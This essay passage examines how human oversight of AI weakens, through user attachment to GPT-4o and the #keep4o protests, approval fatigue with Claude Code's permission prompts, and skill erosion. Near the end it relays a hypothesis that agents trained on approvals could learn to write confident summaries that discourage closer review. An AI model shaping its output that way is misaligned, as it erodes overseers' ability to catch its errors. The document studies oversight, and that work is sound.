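*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, made by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, often as grief for a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users had given the model a name and felt that the character could not survive on another model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

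The loss of choice also angered people. About half of the 31 posts that used the most coercive language for the change, such as "forced", also made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. Lai treats the result as suggestive because there were so few of these posts. The accounts also averaged almost four posts each, so the 31 posts may come from fewer than 31 people.

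Lai didn't measure whether users felt that they and GPT-4o belonged to one group. Most of the users' language describes a bond with an individual, which people can have without sharing a group. When users did take sides, they sometimes treated OpenAI, rather than GPT-5, as the outsider. One asked others not to hate GPT-5, saying it wasn't to blame for OpenAI's greed.

The protests are evidence about pressure on the developer, which can withdraw a model from everyone. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as admitting that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. These users gained about six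 more months of access to the model, whereas laboratory participants who hesitated to switch off a robot usually delayed by seconds.

The second announcement set off new protests, although PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of daily users still relied on GPT-4o. A very small share of users can evidently mount a visible campaign. GPT-4o was no longer the default by then, so the figure doesn't show how many people had once been attached to it.

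A developer that had to withdraw a model quickly because of a dangerous fault might face similar pressure. Giving users plenty of notice would soften the loss but leave the faulty model running for longer. The protests don't show how people supervise an AI's work, since someone who grieves for a chatbot may still have checked every figure it produced.

### Volume, speed and approval fatigue

People can also stop checking an AI because there is too much to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them properly. Users often have to judge all of this while doing their own work.

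In the simple model of when to check, a heavier workload increases the loss from checking. If twenty other drafts are waiting, checking this one takes time from them, and that loss might rise from 4 units to 7, which is more than the expected loss of 6 from not checking. The manager would then skip the check without trusting ALEX-3 any more or feeling any less responsible for its work.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This high approval rate isn't necessarily a failure of oversight, since most of the commands are probably safe.

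A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The website Hyrax reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used its comparison of human and automated review to justify making automatic approval the default for many users, so it had an interest in the outcome. The fall within a session could have come from fatigue or from confidence learned over a run of harmless requests, as with the circuit boards.

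Growing loyalty to the agent is harder to rule out, because apparently no one measured it. But Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its permission requests. Loyalty can't easily explain that difference, since both come from the same agent. Plans arrive less often and give people more to think about. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught an error.

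People may oversee AI differently as they gain experience. The Decoder, citing a study by Anthropic, reports that new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the share above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, but also reports that the rate of interruptions rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer steps in advance and intervene more while the agent is working. Whether they look more or less careful than new users therefore depends on which behavior a researcher counts. Neither count measures whether they intervene when the agent is wrong. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted Claude Code more from the start.

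Mitchell and colleagues warn that long use can weaken the skills that oversight requires. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. A manager who has let ALEX-3 draft every budget for two years may no longer recognise an unusual travel bill.

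Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents could learn to produce confident summaries that discourage a closer look. This is a hypothesis, since they review earlier research and report no experiment of their own. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise.

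These causes could easily be mistaken for the effect of a teammate label. Wiles and colleagues found such an effect in firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts, but those firms may also give agents the most work. Their managers would then have more to review, and might miss more errors whatever the agents were called. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies plant errors in their agents' output. A company that did this could also vary the agent's label at random and record how many items each reviewer had already handled that day. It could then compare tired and fresh reviewers under each label.
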